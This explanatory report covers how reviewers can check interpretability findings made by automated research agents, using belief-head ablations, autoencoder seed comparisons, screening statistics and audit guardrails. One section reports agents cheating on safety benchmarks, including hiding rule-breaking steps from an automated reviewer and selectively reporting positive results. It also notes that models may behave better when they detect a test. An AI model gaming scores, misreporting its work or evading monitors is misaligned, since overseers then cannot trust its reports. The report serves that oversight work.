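The published numbers therefore show that L4.H1 meets three of the five requirements, and it very probably meets the other two. It would fail the comparison with random heads only if their average effect plus two standard deviations reached 0.52, which is hard to reconcile with their having little effect. A large loss of factual knowledge is also unlikely, because the reality task needs the same facts and its accuracy fell by only 0.07. A reviewer should still ask for the missing figures. The fall of 0.07 is also close enough to the limit that the fall on a different set of facts might exceed it.

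Without L4.H1, the model scored below chance on the belief task. Its errors were not random, since it favoured the true location about two times in three. Removing the other three heads had the opposite effect, and the model answered with the location James believed even when asked about reality. This suggests that L4.H1 helps the model use the stated belief and the other heads help it use the true location. That account is a little too simple, because removing L4.H1 also slightly lowered accuracy on the reality task. If the head only pulled answers towards James's belief, accuracy there should have risen.

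Ablation tests whether a head is necessary. Mechanist also tried strengthening the heads, using a probe to predict which task the model was facing. On 149 new facts, this raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B, while a hint in the prompt raised it by 3.1 points. The gain was largest, 15.3 points, in the smaller Pythia-410M, where Mechanist had not localised the belief mechanism cleanly. That model started from a much lower score on the belief task, so it had more room to improve. An agent can therefore improve behaviour by strengthening heads without showing that those heads are the mechanism, and reviewers shouldn't accept such a gain in place of the ablation test.

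### Repeating the work with other data, models and seeds

Mechanist used the same 227 facts to find the belief heads and to test the effect of removing those heads, so some of the measured effect may be specific to those facts. An easy check would be to repeat the removal test on the 149 new facts, which Mechanist used only in the strengthening experiment.

Mechanist repeated the search in Pythia-2.8B, two OLMo models and three Qwen2.5 models, and again found a single head for the belief task, always in the first six layers. For the reality task, it reports three heads in each of the smaller models, nine in Qwen2.5-3B, and 25 in both Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B. The belief result therefore seems to generalise well, but removing 25 heads is much weaker evidence for a distinct mechanism than removing one. Mechanist could only measure answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so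 nobody outside those companies can tell whether these models have similar heads.

Findings that rely on a sparse autoencoder also need to be repeated with autoencoders trained from different random starting points (seeds), because these often share fewer than half their features. Barez and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2026), who compared seeds by pairing the features whose directions were most alike. Common features with a clear meaning tended to recur, while rare or context-specific ones varied a lot. This is a problem for safety work, because a feature for an unusual danger will probably be rare.

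The problem is most serious when an agent compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose it trains one autoencoder on each version and finds that 55,000 of 100,000 features are new. Two autoencoders trained on the original model might differ by 52,000 features, so fine-tuning may explain little of the difference. The agent needs this second comparison before it can attribute any new feature to fine-tuning.

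If a reported feature doesn't appear in a second autoencoder trained with another seed, the finding could still be right. A reviewer can take the feature's direction from the first autoencoder and ablate it in the target model. This test doesn't depend on the second autoencoder, and a strong, specific effect would show that the direction matters to the model's behaviour. But the feature's failure to recur would still be a reason to doubt that the model treats the concept as a single unit. Barez and colleagues say that broader groups of related features may be more consistent, so an agent could reasonably make its claim about the group.

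### Five dimensions of evidence

Researchers often test a method only on the measure that suits it, which makes findings hard to compare. Barez and colleagues propose judging every finding on five dimensions. The table applies them to L4.H1:

| Dimension | What it asks | Evidence for L4.H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | The top-scoring head had a large effect, but there is no comparison across all heads |
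| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components explain? | Ablation changed many answers, but not all |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new seed or rewording? | Similar heads exist in other models; no test of rewording |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Good evidence that the head is necessary and fairly specific; no test of whether it is sufficient |
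| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the model? | No test with people |

They also give formulas. Necessity is the share of performance that disappears with the component:

1 − 0.34 / 0.86 ≈ 0.60

Specificity divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested, ignoring whether each effect is a rise or a fall. With the reality task as the only comparison, L4.H1 scores

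0.52 / (0.52 + 0.07) ≈ 0.88

The three reality heads have a specificity score of 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.14), or 0.80. The 0.14 is the rise in accuracy on the other task, from 0.86 to 1.00. Mechanist's rule would not count this rise, because it limits only falls in accuracy. The specificity score is better for a safety audit, since an unexpected improvement is also a side effect.

A reviewer would test sufficiency by replacing the activity of everything outside the component and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

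Testing all five of the framework's dimensions is expensive, especially with human participants, and Barez and colleagues accept that pass marks may have no theoretical basis. Mechanist's requirement of a 0.30 fall is a pass mark of this kind. Choosing the mark before seeing the result is still useful, because the agent then can't lower it to fit.

### Testing the second modality on fresh inputs

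A finding made in text must be tested on a second modality, such as images, before it can be said to hold for both. The agent should run this test with everything it learned from text unchanged, including the components, the direction and the strength of any intervention. If it adjusts these after seeing how the model responds to images, it is searching again and will need a new set of images to check the result.

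Researchers could test the belief heads in a vision-language model by showing it a photograph of a red ball with the sentence "James believes the ball is blue." The model would then complete "James thinks the ball is" and "In reality, the ball is". The ball's real color here comes from the picture, not from the model's training. If a head found with text alone helps the model use James's belief, removing that head should make the model answer "red" to both. Removing random heads from the same layers should have much less effect.

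The strongest check on a reported safety risk would be to predict which pictures will lead the model to answer harmful requests. Suppose an agent reports that fine-tuning has weakened a refusal direction, and that pictures with a low score along it are now the most dangerous. Reviewers could collect 200 new harmful requests with pictures, have the agent rank them by this score, and only then collect the model's answers. If the model answers far more of the 50 lowest-scoring requests than of the 50 highest-scoring, the score has some predictive value.

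The reviewers should also have a language model rank the same requests without access to the activations. If its ranking predicts the failures equally well, the risk may be real, but the internal analysis has added little.

The pictures used to check a finding should come from new sources. In the study of ten vision-language models, for example, the picture neurons mattered mainly on pictures like those used to find them, and testing on more pictures from the original collection would not have revealed this.

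### Why a screen needs confirmation

An agent may examine so many features that most of its alarms are false, even when its screening test is accurate. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 100,000 features, of which 100 are relevant to a danger, and the test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These invented numbers are favorable to the test.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
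| Features | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged features, about 8%, are relevant. False alarms outnumber real findings because irrelevant features were far more common to begin with. An agent that presents its most alarming example from this list could easily have picked a false alarm.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it will pass 81 of the relevant features and about ten of the others, so 89% of the remaining features will be relevant. But the mistakes may well be related. If both tests use a language model to judge whether the texts that activate a feature look dangerous, a feature for crime reporting could pass both. An ablation or steering experiment is a better second test because it measures how the feature affects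 the target model's behaviour.

### Having people review a blind sample

People can't examine every feature, so Barez and colleagues suggest having experts review a random sample of an automated system's explanations, for example 5%, with easy and hard cases and several kinds of feature. The experts shouldn't know which explanations were chosen at random, which an automatic check flagged, and which have already passed other tests. Otherwise they may look harder for faults in the flagged ones and check the rest less carefully.

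In the invented example, a 5% sample of the flagged features would contain about 54, of which four or five would be relevant. That is enough to show that most of the flags are false alarms. Sampling is much worse at revealing what the screen missed. A 5% sample of the unflagged features would contain nearly 5,000 features but, on average, only 0.5 of the ten that the screen missed. A more practical way to estimate how much a screen misses is to test it on features whose role people already know and count how many it finds.

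Experts can also test whether an explanation is useful, since a convincing one can still add nothing. One group sees the explanation and another doesn't, and both predict the model's answers to new inputs. The difference in their accuracy measures how much the explanation helps.

### What a null result means

Suppose a model answers 133 safety questions, the number in Mechanist's laboratory test, without a single unsafe answer. Its true failure rate might not be zero. The usual upper bound is the rate p at which a run of 133 safe answers would happen only 5% of the time:

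(1 − p)¹³³ = 0.05

This gives an upper bound of about 2.2% on the failure rate. The common shortcut of dividing three by the number of tests gives 2.3%. A model that fails at that rate would give more than 200 unsafe answers to 10,000 such questions. Testers would need about 30,000 questions without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

The bound also assumes that the questions are a random sample of the situations that matter. It doesn't cover behaviour that appears only with a trigger absent from the questions, and it can greatly understate the risk if the model detects the test and behaves better than usual.

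An internal search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because there is often no sample size to put into a formula. The result depends on how often the method finds a problem that is really there. Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and their method would find it half the time and never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

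(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

so the search has reduced their concern from 20% to 11%. With a method that finds 90% of such behaviours, it would have dropped to 2.4%. Auditing games such as AuditBench can supply these detection rates, although the rates may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

A null result can also have more specific causes. A dangerous concept may be missing from one autoencoder's dictionary but present when the autoencoder is trained with another seed. An ablation may have no effect because other components take over. A report of "no risk found" is therefore useful only if it includes what the agent searched for, where it looked, and how often the same procedure finds known problems.

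### Agents that favour their own results

An agent's explanation of its findings may be misleading. Barez and colleagues warn that language models may report only their positive results, or fit an explanation to what the user seems to want to hear. An agent that tries ten layers, finds an effect in one and describes only that layer gives a false impression, even if it has no intention to deceive and every number it reports is correct.

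Agents also sometimes cheat when they have a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would make small models safer. The agents tried to raise the models' scores on public safety benchmarks. The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, or about 38. The cheating was mostly of three kinds:

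- submitting the same method again in the hope of a luckier score
- building training data to imitate the benchmark
- hiding a step that broke the rules, such as secret use of benchmark data, from the automated reviewer

Resubmitting a method several times can produce an apparent improvement even if the method is no better. If its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five attempts will typically be about 2.3 points above its true average. An interpretability agent could inflate its result in the same way by rerunning a steering experiment with new random seeds and reporting the best run.

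The 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. It also comes from agents with a clear numerical target, and an agent that writes explanations may have fewer or less obvious chances to cheat.

Chen and colleagues took several precautions that would suit interpretability research. Each agent had to write a short paper about its method before training, and the system froze the text so that the agent couldn't change its reasoning to fit the result. One monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the paper. Any edit to the code required new approval. The monitor that looked for shortcuts ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

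The researchers also used access controls, rather than instructions, to hide one benchmark from the agents. They later used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a fully independent test. They therefore treated the automated auditing tool Petri, which they had not used to make that choice, as the final test. A reviewer of an interpretability finding likewise needs a set of inputs that neither the agent nor the people who selected its best result have used.

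### Guardrails for routine use

These checks are manageable for one finding, but an automated system may produce thousands. If it explains one kind of feature incorrectly, it can repeat the mistake for every feature of that kind. Errors can also build up when developers use the explanations to improve a model that then generates the next explanations. Barez and colleagues therefore propose five layers of guardrails, starting with blind human review.

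In the second layer, the system generates each explanation several times, with different settings or a different language model, and sends inconsistent ones for review. It also runs causal tests on a share of the explanations and records how many fail. Consistency alone is weak evidence, since several language models could make the same mistake.

In the third layer, auditors build features whose activations are designed to produce a false explanation, then check whether the agent gives that explanation. For a multimodal system, they could make a feature respond to a harmless logo that appears in every picture of a weapon, and see whether the agent labels the feature "weapon".

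The fourth layer requires the system to report its confidence and publish an error rate estimated on features people already understand. Barez and colleagues consider overconfidence more dangerous than underconfidence.

Finally, regulators should treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it has passed human or causal checks, and they should be able to reproduce any analysis that supports a safety decision. They should also have old findings rechecked whenever the analysis system improves or developers fine-tune the target model. For example, if a company trains a chatbot to accept pictures after an agent has audited it, the audit report describes a version no longer in use.
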